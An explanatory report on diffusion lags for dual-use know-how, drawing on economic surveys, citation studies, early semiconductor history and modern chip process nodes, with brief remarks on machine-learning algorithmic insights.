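# How long dual-use technical know-how takes to spread from leaders to followers: chip making, cryptography and machine learning

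## What a diffusion lag is and how it is measured

Diffusion is the spread of technical know-how from leaders, who have it first, to followers. The diffusion lag is the time between a leader acquiring a piece of know-how and a follower acquiring it. Economists ask firms about these lags in surveys, historians work them out from declassified papers, and people who follow machine learning estimate them from models' test scores. These methods do not all measure the same interval, so comparing their results directly can mislead.

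This report is about process know-how, which is knowledge of how to make or compute something, as distinct from the finished product. Someone who buys a computer chip learns almost nothing about how the factory made it. Even a full set of drawings may not reveal the process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the US export rules, uses "build-to-print" technology to mean drawings from which a capable manufacturer can produce an item without learning the design method or the detailed manufacturing know-how behind it. Engineers write some process know-how down in recipes, code and manuals. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holders cannot fully write down and that passes mainly through people and practice.

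Know-how is dual-use when it has both civil and military uses. The same methods make chips for phones and missiles, and the same mathematics protects bank transfers and army orders. Export rules cover this knowledge as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of technology includes conversations and what a visitor can see, and the European Union's rules cover technical assistance, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*.

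### Basic terms in chip making, cryptography and machine learning

Chip makers build many copies of a circuit on a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into chips. A process node is a named generation of this manufacturing, such as 7 nanometres (nm). The name no longer matches a physical length, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses a chart in an industry roadmap to identify its "16/14 nanometer node". Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

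Cryptography protects information by transforming it using a secret. A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptanalysis is the study of such a system, or of its inputs and outputs, to recover the message or the key.

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory keeps the same machines but finds methods four times as efficient, its effective compute quadruples. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how behind such gains, and for know-how that improves AI systems in other ways.

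### Knowing, matching and disclosing

The word "diffusion" covers three different lags, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that in January 2010 a chip maker called Alder finds a new way of cleaning wafers, which raises its yield from 50% to 80%. In January 2011 engineers at a rival, Birch, learn from an equipment supplier exactly how Alder does it. Birch spends the next two and a half years adjusting its own machines and reaches 80% in July 2013. Alder first describes the method publicly in January 2020, in a journal.

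The knowledge lag, the time until outsiders know how the thing is done, is one year. The matching lag, the time until a follower achieves the same result in practice, is three and a half years. The disclosure lag, the time until the originator or an official release makes the secret public, is ten years. A historian who had only the journal article would conclude that Alder kept the method secret for ten years, although Birch knew it after one.

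Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), economists who surveyed American research managers, distinguished learning about a competitor's innovation from duplicating it. They asked how long a firm would need to duplicate the innovation well enough "to have a significant impact on the market", so a copy that worked once in a laboratory would not count. They reasoned that duplication in this sense should take at least as long as finding out what the competitor had made and how it worked.

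In machine learning the difference can be very large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to a thief without the computers, data and engineers needed to use it. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of improving a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the core techniques before publication could have used them to improve every language model it was able to train, but it would not have obtained a working model.

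The three events need not come in Alder's order, and some may never come. Birch might have matched Alder by reaching 80% with a different cleaning method, without ever learning Alder's. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that an AI capability usually gets cheaper to copy after its first demonstration, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A follower that cannot afford to match the leader this year may therefore be able to in three years, without any leak. If an outsider has already found and published the same method, the originator's eventual disclosure reveals only who had it first.

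### Who is following

The lag also depends on the follower. The nearest rival has staff, equipment and money much like the leader's, and often lacks only the technique itself. A distant rival works in the same field but lacks several things, such as the latest machines or experienced people, so it needs years of work even with a complete description of the technique. A public follower works only from openly available information. Examples include academic researchers and developers of open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

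How long Alder's secret lasted depends on which follower is considered. In the example, Birch was Alder's nearest rival. A distant rival, with older machines and no friendly supplier, might have reached 80% yield in 2018. A university group would have learned the method from the journal in 2020 but, having no factory, might never reach that yield.

Even within one class, a researcher must also choose whether to measure the lag until the first follower succeeds or until the typical one does. If one rival catches up in two years and nine others take ten, "two years" and "ten years" are both accurate summaries. Levin and colleagues therefore asked separately how many firms could duplicate an innovation at all.

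### How know-how travels

Levin and colleagues' questionnaire covered most of the routes below, as well as licensing, where the leader sells permission to use its technology.

- Study of the product: a follower buys the thing, takes it apart or probes its behaviour, and works back to the method (reverse engineering).
- Publication: the leader's own people describe the method in papers, patents or talks.
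- Hiring: an employee changes firms and takes along the tacit part as well as the written part.
- Shared suppliers: a company that sells machines or materials to both sides carries what it learned from one to the other.
- Theft: someone copies files, bribes an insider or listens in.
- Independent rediscovery: a follower finds the same thing through its own research, without any leak.

How know-how can spread depends partly on what kind it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask, among other things, how large an insight is, how many employees need it for their work, and whether outsiders can infer it from how the system behaves. One person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but a training system of tens of thousands of lines is much harder to take. Some tricks leave no visible trace in the product.

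Independent rediscovery differs from the other routes because no knowledge passes from leader to follower. It still closes the diffusion lag, because it ends the leader's advantage. The length of a lag therefore does not reveal its cause. In a three-year lag, a spy could have taken the method in an afternoon and the follower needed the rest of the time to make it work, or the follower could have spent all three years on its own research. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to lengthen the lag by keeping better secrets, because secrecy does not slow a rival who was going to find the method anyway.

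### Looking backward and looking forward

A follower either has the method for a cipher or does not, but chip yields and machine learning test scores improve gradually. For these, a follower's lag can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

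yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the backward-looking gap as a formula, D − T. D is the date on which the follower's model came out, and T is the earliest date on which any leader's model scored at least as high. The result is a gap at one level of capability, and it leaves open how far the leader has moved on since.

Suppose a leader reached a score of 50 in January 2020 and a follower reaches it in January 2022. The backward-looking gap in January 2022 is two years. The forward-looking gap depends on the leader's score at that date and on how fast the follower improves afterwards.

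| Invented case | Leader's score in January 2022 | Follower reaches that score | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 10 points a year throughout | 70 | January 2024 | 2 years | 2 years |
| The follower speeds up to 20 points a year from 2022 | 70 | January 2023 | 2 years | 1 year |
| The follower slows to 5 points a year from 2022 | 70 | January 2026 | 2 years | 4 years |
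| The leader gained 30 points during 2021; the follower gains 10 a year | 90 | January 2026 | 2 years | 4 years |

The backward-looking gap is two years in every row because it depends only on when each side reached 50. It also works as a forecast if the pace is steady, but it can mislead badly if the pace changes. In the last row, for example, the leader has already pulled further ahead, but the backward-looking gap is still two years.

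The two gaps are the same kind of interval measured at different scores. L(s) is the time between the leader first reaching score s and the follower first reaching it. In January 2022 the backward-looking gap is L(50), which is complete. The forward-looking gap, if the leader has only just reached 70, is L(70), which is still running. Once a lag is complete, its length is fixed, whichever end it is counted from. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data*, a paper on epidemics, likewise notes that the interval between two patients' infections is the same whether counted forward from the person who passed on the infection or backward from the person who caught it. However, a chart that plots each lag at the leader's date can look quite different from one that plots it at the follower's.

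### Typical lags, long tails and missing secrets

A few lags far longer than the rest, known as a long tail, pull the mean well above the median. If five hypothetical secrets lasted 1, 1, 2, 3 and 23 years, the median (the middle value) would be 2 years. The mean (the sum divided by the number of cases) would be 6 years, even though four of the five secrets were out within 3 years.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they measure delays such as the time from infection to first symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting a mean or median, a measure of spread, and a range of quantiles. A quantile is the time within which a given share of delays end; half end within the 50% quantile, or median, and 95% within the 95% quantile. Early quantiles show how soon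 an event may happen and late ones show how long to keep watching for it, so both matter to a leader with a secret.

Dates are often imprecise as well. If the records show only that a discovery was made in 1980 and rediscovered in 1983, the lag could be anywhere from two to four years. Surveys that ask respondents to choose a range of months or years, as the one by Levin and colleagues did, are imprecise in the same way.

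A worse problem is that the longest-kept secrets are the least likely to appear in the data. A researcher with access to the leader's files can list every secret and record those still hidden when the study ends as "at least 30 years". Statisticians call this right censoring. An outsider has to start from the revelations and trace each one back to its origin, so a secret that nobody has revealed or rediscovered never enters the list, even as a lower bound. This is called right truncation, though people often use "censoring" loosely for both. If two secrets still hidden after 30 years are added to the five above, the median rises from 2 years to 3 and the mean to at least 13, but the outsider would miss both increases.

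*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those who fell ill on 20 March can be in the sample only if they died within about 16 days, and those who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about 5. The later group will therefore seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed. The same problem affects data on how long secrets take to spread. In 2020, a discovery made in 1970 could show a lag of up to 50 years and one made in 2010 a lag of at most 10, so a plain list of known cases will suggest that diffusion is speeding up whether or not it is.

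The error can be large enough to change policy. Charniga and colleagues cite an early estimate of the mean time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms, which rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction for truncation. A quarantine based on the uncorrected figure would have lasted 10 days instead of 14.

Growth in the number of innovations shortens observed lags too. Suppose half of all innovations take one year to match and half take three, for a true mean of two years. Suppose also that the leader's output doubles annually: 10 innovations in year 1, then 20, 40 and 80. In year 5, followers match 40 of the 80 innovations from year 4, with a lag of one year, and 10 of the 20 from year 2, with a lag of three. The mean lag of these 50 is 1.4 years, although copying has not become faster, because recent innovations are more numerous and only those with short lags have had time to be matched. Charniga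 and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the date they began and correcting for truncation, where the data allow it.

No correction can fully account for secrets that outlast the period of observation. If the longest observable lag is 40 years, the known cases show how lags of up to 40 years are distributed, but not what share of all secrets lasts longer. Suppose half of the known secrets came out within five years. If the known secrets are 80% of the total, the share of all secrets that came out within five years is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If they are 20% of the total, it is 10%. Seaman and colleagues warn that the sample may be missing a separate group of secrets with far longer delays. A curve that fits the known cases well does little to rule this out, since nobody can check the fit beyond the years observed.

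## Surveys of how quickly rivals learn and copy

In the 1980s two groups of American economists asked firms how fast new technology spread. Edwin Mansfield measured knowledge lags in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms on when rivals learned of their plans and methods. Levin and colleagues estimated matching lags by asking research managers how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation.

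### How soon rivals find out

Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months of the decision, and learned how it worked in detail within about a year of its development. If a project takes three years, rivals will typically hear of it by the halfway point, when they can begin their own research, and learn how the result works in about the fourth year.

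Levin and colleagues report from the same study that, in nine of the ten industries they cite, the median respondent thought rivals knew how a new product worked within six to twelve months. Anyone who buys a product can take it apart, so these figures are a weaker guide to methods used only inside a factory.

### How soon rivals can copy

The 1983 survey by Levin and colleagues drew 650 replies from 130 "lines of business", fairly narrow industries such as semiconductors or petroleum refining. The economists took the median reply in each industry and counted how many industries fell into each range of time. For new processes, 129 industries gave usable answers.

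| New process | Under 6 months | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years | Timely copying not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 0 | 4 | 72 | 37 | 9 | 7 |
| Major, unpatented | 2 | 20 | 84 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Typical, patented | 0 | 40 | 73 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 8 | 66 | 47 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the counts from left to right shows that, for a major unpatented process, 22 of the 129 industries (17%) put the time at a year or less, 106 (82%) put it within three years, and 123 (95%) within five.

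Of the 129 industries, 22 fall below the range of one to three years and 84 fall within it, so the midpoint, 64.5, lies 42.5 industries into the group of 84. If those 84 are spread evenly across the range, the median is 1 + 2 × (42.5/84), or 2.0 years. For a typical unpatented process, the same method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (56.5/66) years, or about 11 months.

| New process | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Interpolated median |
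|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 3% | 59% | 88% | 2.7 years |
| Major, unpatented | 17% | 82% | 95% | 2.0 years |
| Typical, patented | 31% | 88% | 98% | 1.7 years |
| Typical, unpatented | 57% | 94% | 98% | 0.9 years |

The even spread is an assumption. The raw counts show only that the median for a major unpatented process lies between one and three years. If the industries bunch towards one year, the median is lower than an even spread implies. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example, gives 1.7 years.

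If rivals take about a year to learn how a process works, as Mansfield found, these figures suggest that they need roughly another year to copy a major one. Copying a typical improvement seems to take no longer than finding out about it. These estimates are rough because the two studies asked different people about different innovations, but the reported costs also suggest that copying takes real work. In 112 of the 127 industries with responses on cost, the median manager thought that duplicating a major unpatented process would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development (R&D).

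Patents add about eight months to the median matching lag for a major process. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) likewise found that patenting firms faced less imitation, but that patents had no significant effect on how far research findings leaked. Patents may therefore lengthen the matching lag without changing the knowledge lag. However, for each kind of innovation, Levin and colleagues found between two and fourteen industries where managers said that patents made copying cheaper or quicker. In a disproportionate number of these industries, managers also complained that patent documents disclosed too much.

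### What the copying times leave out

The percentages are shares of industries, so 82% is not the chance that rivals will copy a particular process within three years. An industry whose median answer is two years may have some processes that rivals copy in months and others that they fail to copy for a decade. Medians hide most of that variation, so the lags of individual innovations must be more spread out than the table suggests, probably with a longer tail. The medians for 55 of the 130 industries are also based on only one or two respondents.

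All the answers are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the paper, doubted that one person's five on a seven-point scale meant the same as another's. This objection applies less to the copying times, which respondents gave in months and years. The reported times also differed between industries by more than chance would explain, except those for typical patented processes.

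The wording of the question matters more, because a copy counted only if it affected the market. The answers therefore include the time to get a factory running, which lengthens the lag. But copies that are worse than the original could also count. A chip maker whose yield is still well below the leader's might sell enough chips to hurt the leader, and a manager could reasonably call that duplication.

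The question was also hypothetical. It concerned how long copying would take, but a rival may start late or never try. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, an overview of his own and others' research, describes a study that comes closer to measuring actual imitation. He and his co-workers collected data on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, 34 of which rivals had already imitated. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. Interpolating the product answers in the survey by Levin and colleagues suggests that rivals could copy a major patented product within four years in 71% of industries, and a typical one in 92%. The samples differ, but one would expect the survey figures to be higher if some products attract no imitator.

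On average, imitators needed about 70% of the time the innovator had taken, counted from the start of applied research to the first sale. The ratio varied widely, and for about half of the products it was below 40% or above 100%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, and Mansfield often traced this to the innovator's specialized know-how, which patents do not disclose.

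Imitation time in this ratio runs from the start of the imitator's own research, so the ratio does not measure the diffusion lag. Suppose an innovator spends five years on a product and an imitator needs 3.5. If the imitator starts a year after the launch, it will finish 4.5 years after the launch. If it learns of the project 18 months after the innovator decides to develop the product, and starts at once, it will finish at about the same time as the innovator. Early news of a project can therefore shorten the lag even without any information about the method.

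The estimates also cover only a small group of followers. In 109 of 129 industries, the median manager thought that at most five firms could duplicate a major new process. Wider adoption takes far longer, and Mansfield found that in coal, steel, railroads and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to begin using an important new technique. Some of that delay was probably reluctance, since firms that expected higher returns tended to adopt sooner.

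### How long before others cite the work

Citations offer a way to time the spread of knowledge without asking managers. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, studied 230,000 scientific papers published between 1981 and 1999 by 200 American firms with large research budgets, and 640,000 citations to them from papers by other firms. They fitted a curve to the probability that a paper is cited after a lag of L years:

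p(L) = α × e^(−β₁L) × (1 − e^(−β₂L))

The constant α sets the overall level, the middle factor falls as the paper goes out of date, and the last factor rises as word of the paper spreads. The curve peaks at about 1/β₁ years when β₂ is small, as it was in the estimates. The peak came at 3.3 years for science passing between firms and at 4.8 years for the same firms' patented technology.

These are the most common lags, and the distribution has a long right tail. Adams and colleagues show that the mean lag is about twice the most common one, or roughly 6.6 years for science and 9.6 for technology. Neither the most common lags nor the means are directly comparable with the medians from the manager surveys.

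A citation also comes well after the researcher learns from a paper, because the researcher has to do work that uses it and get that work published. Firms' citations to their own papers peaked at 1.8 years, although no knowledge had to pass between companies. Citations by other firms peaked 1.5 years later, and that difference is a better guide to how long science took to pass from one firm to another. It is not far from Mansfield's figure of a year, but it is probably still too long, since colleagues inside a firm can read a paper before a journal has finished reviewing it.

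Science may spread faster than technology because scientists earn credit by publishing first. Citations are an imperfect way to compare the two, since patent examiners and attorneys choose many of the citations in patents, whereas authors control the citations in papers. Both measures also track knowledge only after its owner has disclosed it, so they reveal little about what firms keep secret, such as an unpublished factory recipe.

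### How rivals learn

Levin and colleagues also asked managers to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Route | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent R&D | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Hiring the innovator's R&D staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
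| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so the ranking of publications, reverse engineering and hiring as ways to learn about processes means little. Reverse engineering is clearly more useful for learning about products than about processes. The survey's list of ways to learn does not include theft.

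Independent R&D was rated highest in both columns, but the category covers more than independent rediscovery. The question was about learning a competitor's technology, and one manager who tested the questionnaire described R&D aimed at working out what a competitor had done. A laboratory that knows a rival has succeeded, and roughly how, has an advantage over one starting from nothing. The ratings do not separate these two cases, so they are not enough to conclude that better secrecy would do little to slow rivals.

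The averages also hide differences between industries. The economists sorted industries into three groups by their answers about processes. The 68 industries in one group relied mainly on licensing and independent R&D. In another 43, hiring scored 5.1 and conversations 4.8, so know-how there seems to have moved largely with people. The remaining 19 found most routes unproductive. The groups overlapped considerably, but a rule against poaching staff would presumably matter far more in some industries than in others.

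### Semiconductors and the 1994 survey

Managers also rated ways of protecting the advantage from a new process. Across all industries, lead time scored 5.1 out of 7, moving quickly down the learning curve 5.0, secrecy 4.3 and patents to prevent duplication 3.5. The learning curve is the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience. For semiconductors, Levin and colleagues give scores only for patents, which managers rated 3.2 for processes and 4.5 for products. They cite earlier studies of the industry that found lead time and learning curves to be the main ways chip firms profited from innovation.

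A high score for lead time does not mean that rivals take long to copy. Most copying times in the survey were uncorrelated with how well lead time or learning curves worked, and the few significant correlations were below 0.15. A firm that is only a year ahead can still profit if it uses the year to cut costs and win customers.

Chip firms also shared a good deal openly. Each new design or process built on earlier ones, often other firms' patented work, so firms commonly licensed patents to one another. Established firms rarely licensed a newcomer until it had a significant position in the market. The lag could therefore be much shorter for an incumbent than for an entrant.

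*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) provides the missing semiconductor figures, from a 1994 survey of 1,478 American R&D laboratories. Respondents estimated the share of their innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. The 18 laboratories working on semiconductors and related equipment reported that secrecy had been effective for 58% of their process innovations, lead time for 48%, manufacturing capabilities for 43% and patents for 23%. Across all industries, the figures were 51% for secrecy and 38% for lead time. The 1983 results on learning curves cannot be checked directly against this survey because it dropped that question.

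The largest change was in secrecy. Across the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare, secrecy ranked first or second for protecting processes in 12 industries in 1983 and 31 in 1994. The two surveys used different scales and somewhat different lists of options, which may account for part of the shift. They compared only large firms because the earlier survey had covered only publicly traded companies. They also cite a separate 1995 survey of 236 firms, in which secrecy also ranked high for protecting products.

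More secrecy might mean longer lags. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (Cohen and Walsh, 2000) used the same 1994 data and found that where secrecy worked better, fewer laboratories said that information from rivals had suggested new projects. This measures how much information flowed but doesn't measure how long it took, and *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* ranks forms of protection without estimating copying times. The estimate of two years for a major process still rests on what managers thought in 1983, when they were asked in a questionnaire to name major innovations from the previous ten to fifteen years.

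The estimate is also American. Cohen, Goto and colleagues found in *R&D spillovers, patents and the incentives to innovate in Japan* (2002) that more research knowledge flowed between Japanese rivals than between American ones, and that patents did more to spread it in Japan.

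## Dates at which chip makers matched the leader

Researchers can use production dates to check managers' beliefs about how long matching takes. The lag for each rival is the time between the leader's first sale of a new device and the rival's first sale of its own. Unlike the hypothetical answers that Levin and colleagues collected, these lags include any time the firms spent hesitating.

John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) dated the spread of new devices in the early semiconductor industry from the United States to other countries. McNicol (1974), discussing Tilton's book in *Book Reviews*, noted that followers seldom repeat the whole process of innovation. Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, dated the arrival of new devices in Britain firm by firm.

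### Twenty devices in the British market

Lake collected more than 1,000 observations on over 70 firms and 30 innovations from company visits, trade journals, advertisements and sellers' lists. He chose a core set of 20 innovations from the early 1950s onwards. He counted a device only when a firm sold it in Britain in commercial quantities, which excluded trial offers. He measured each firm's lag from the first commercial sale anywhere in the world, usually in the United States, to that firm's first sale in Britain.

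Lake assumed that the logarithm of this lag follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The lag itself then has a lognormal distribution, in which entries climb quickly to a peak and tail off slowly. The procedure for each device had four steps:

1. Measure each firm's lag in years, MS.
2. Put the firms in order of entry, and express each position as a share of N*, the number of firms that eventually entered.
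3. Convert each share to z, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve reaches that share. A share of 50% gives z = 0, and 84% gives z = 1.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(MS) = μ + σz.

The intercept μ gives the median lag, e^μ, and the slope σ measures how spread out the entries are. Entry is fastest at a lag of e^(μ − σ²) years.

The planar transistor, a flat design that suited batch production, attracted the most firms. Fairchild, an American company, first sold it in 1960, and 37 firms eventually sold it in Britain. On the fitted line, ln(MS) = 1.270 + 0.577z, half of the firms had entered after 3.6 years (e^1.270) and 84% after 6.3 years (e^(1.270 + 0.577)). Entry peaked at 2.6 years.

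The table gives results for seven devices, in years after the first sale anywhere. The last three columns follow from Lake's fitted coefficients.

| Device | Firms | First British sale | Peak of entry | Half of firms in | 90% of firms in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-contact transistor | 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Diffused mesa transistor | 17 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Epitaxial transistor | 25 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
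| Planar transistor | 37 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| p-MOS integrated circuit | 22 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Tunnel diode | 15 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Unijunction transistor | 5 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 12.3 |

Averaged over the 20 innovations, the first British sale came after 1.4 years and half of the firms had entered after 3.2 years, with a σ of 0.67 on a log scale. This σ corresponds to a multiplier of e^0.67, or about 1.95, which Lake incorrectly describes as a standard deviation of 1.9 years. About two-thirds of entries therefore fall between roughly 1.6 and 6.3 years (3.2 ÷ 1.95 and 3.2 × 1.95). The same coefficients put 90% of entries within 7.6 years and imply a mean of 4.0 years, close to the 4.07 years Lake found by averaging firms' lags directly.

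The lognormal line accounted for more than 90% of the variation for over half of the devices. However, any list of firms sorted by date of entry rises steadily, and other skewed curves might fit about as well, so this is weaker evidence for a lognormal pattern than the percentage suggests. The paper was also a preliminary draft, and some of its figures are inconsistent. For example, the fitted median for the silicon alloy-junction diode is 3.1 years, but the paper puts the first British sale at 3.7 years.

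The medians also describe only the firms that entered, so the 37 exclude companies that tried to make planar transistors and gave up, as well as those that never tried. Truncation makes the lags for the newest devices look too short, since later entrants are missing.

### Which firms were quick

For 13 of the more important innovations, Lake averaged the lags of the first three British-based firms and the first three American-based firms to sell in Britain.

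| Period | Devices | British-based firms | American-based firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1958 | 4 | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 1959–1963 | 4 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1964–1968 | 4 | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1969–1975 | 1 | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |

For a quarter of a century, the quickest British firms therefore stayed two to three years behind the first sale. This lag is close to the 2.0 years that the survey by Levin and colleagues implied for a major unpatented process, although the two methods are very different.

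The American column should be read differently because an American firm might have made a device at home for years before deciding to sell it in Britain. Its lag therefore partly reflects its interest in a small foreign market. In the 1950s, few American firms had begun selling there.

Lake reports an average lag of 3.3 years for British-based companies and 4.2 for American ones. The British average leaves out three companies that Lake considered peripheral, with lags of 5.0, 5.8 and 6.8 years. Including them raises the British average to 4.0, which removes most of the difference. Lags varied more between individual companies than between the national averages. Fairchild averaged 2.2 years and Texas Instruments 2.5, both shorter than the 2.7 years of Ferranti, the fastest British firm.

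The evidence on firm size is less clear than Lake's summary, which concludes that larger firms introduced new products earlier. Lake's index for 17 American companies gave a firm 12 points for being first into the British market with a device, 11 for being second, and so on down to 1. Worldwide sales and years of experience in Britain together accounted for 75% of the variation in this index. But a firm could also score highly by selling many devices, even if it was slow to introduce each one. The sales figures were from 1973, after most of the introductions, so early entry may have made some of these firms large.

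Firms that were fast in one technology were not always fast in the next. Among the 17 most active American firms in Britain, scores for planar devices had a correlation of 0.68 with scores for the older transistors and diodes, but only 0.19 with scores for integrated circuits.

### What Bell's openness did to the lag

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was unusually generous with the transistor. It built the first one in December 1947 and announced it in July 1948. Within six weeks, three British laboratories had independently reproduced it, according to *The Growth and Decline of the Semiconductor Industry within the U.K. 1950-1985* (Morris, 1994). *Breakthrough Technologies* (Hoeren, Guadagno and Wunsch-Vincent, 2015) reports that Philips, in the Netherlands, had a working transistor after one week. It also reports that two German physicists working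 in France, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, discovered the transistor independently and applied for a patent on their version in August 1948.

Production took years longer. Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and three other American firms started in 1951 and were making only about 8,400 transistors a month between them by 1952. In Britain, Standard Telephones and Cables began in 1952, and Plessey followed in 1957 with a later type of transistor. The first British production came almost four years after the transistor was announced but only about a year after the first American production, so most of the delay was due to problems that the leader had not solved either.

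AT&T helped its followers by licensing its transistor patents widely, disclosing the methods needed for production and inviting interested firms to visit, according to Langlois and Steinmueller in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. At a symposium in April 1952, Bell taught crystal growing and device fabrication to an audience that included seven companies operating in Britain. Morris writes that several of them began making transistors under license almost immediately. Japanese firms started between 1953 and the mid-1950s, and *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* records that Sony sold its first transistor radio in August 1955, after acquiring patents from Western Electric.

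AT&T expected licensing to bring it better components for its telephone network. One of its vice presidents said that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions". Its licenses also gave it access to other firms' inventions. Hoeren and colleagues add that antitrust policy pushed the main patent holders towards liberal licensing.

A second symposium, in January 1956, covered diffusion, a much more precise way of forming a transistor's layers. Ferranti attended and was selling silicon transistors made by this method in 1958, about two years later. Texas Instruments had introduced a silicon transistor in 1954 using an older technique, and nobody else made one for three years. Bell's teaching may have shortened the delay, though two cases are too few to say by how much.

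Lake's figures suggest a similar but narrower conclusion, that licensing helped firms in the middle of the field catch up with those at the front. British licensees of American firms reached the market after an average of 3.3 years, compared with 4.6 for companies that only exported to Britain. Firms also entered the market closer together when a device had more British licensees. But Lake found no sign that licensing made the first British sale happen sooner, and suggests that it may have delayed that sale, since some firms perhaps waited for a license.

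Followers still had work to do even with complete access to the leader's knowledge. Morris reports that Texas Instruments' factory in Bedford, England, had considerable help from its American parent, yet its planar production lines made no profit for well over a year after they started running. British firms in the 1960s also lacked local makers of diffusion furnaces, crystal pullers and wire bonders, so they had to build these machines or import them. Some of the delay came from the companies' own judgment. When the Ministry of Defence offered five British companies research money for integrated circuits in February 1959, all but Plessey were skeptical.

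### Modern process nodes

By the 2010s only a few companies were still competing to make the most advanced chips, so there is no modern equivalent of Lake's 37 planar-transistor firms. The lags of individual companies are easier to follow. Taiwan's TSMC and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, make chips that other firms design. South Korea's Samsung and the American company Intel make both their own designs and other firms'.

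The table compares chip makers at three steps. A FinFET is a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin, which gives the gate better control over the current. The labels "7 nm class" and "5 nm class" each group processes of roughly similar density, whatever their makers call them. Intel sold its 7 nm class process as "10 nm" and its 5 nm class process as "Intel 4". Brackets show the lag from the leader's date.

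| First volume production | Intel | TSMC | Samsung | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET transistors | Late 2011 (leader) | Mid-2015 (3.5 years) | Early 2015 (3 years) | Late 2019 (8 years) |
| 7 nm class | Mid-2019 (1 year) | April 2018 (leader) | October 2018 (6 months) | By mid-2022 (about 4 years at most) |
| 5 nm class | 2023 (about 3 years) | Spring 2020 (leader) | 2020 (under a year) | None by June 2026 (over 6 years so far) |

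Most of these dates come from the manufacturers' announcements, and companies define volume production differently. One may count from the first customer wafers and another from the first product on sale, which can easily shift a date by half a year. A six-month lag between TSMC and Samsung therefore shows little more than that they were close.

SMIC announced its FinFET process but not its 7 nm one. For the 7 nm process, the table gives the date when outsiders reported that chips made with it were already shipping, so the true lag may be shorter. SMIC calls this process N+1, and *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes two later versions. N+2, an improved version, appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, a phone chip from the Chinese company Huawei. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, used in Huawei phones at the end of 2025.

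The lead also passed from Intel to TSMC. Intel was at least three years ahead of everyone else with FinFETs, but about three years behind TSMC at the 5 nm class. The nearest rivals' lags in the table range from six months to three and a half years, which overlaps heavily with the lags of Lake's early entrants half a century earlier. SMIC's lags are longer, and it had not yet closed the last one at the time of the 2026 analysis.

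### How a teardown identifies a process

Outsiders can learn a lot about a secret manufacturing process by cutting up a chip. Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory belongs to a research firm that sells chip teardowns. It took apart the Kirin 9030 and compared it with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

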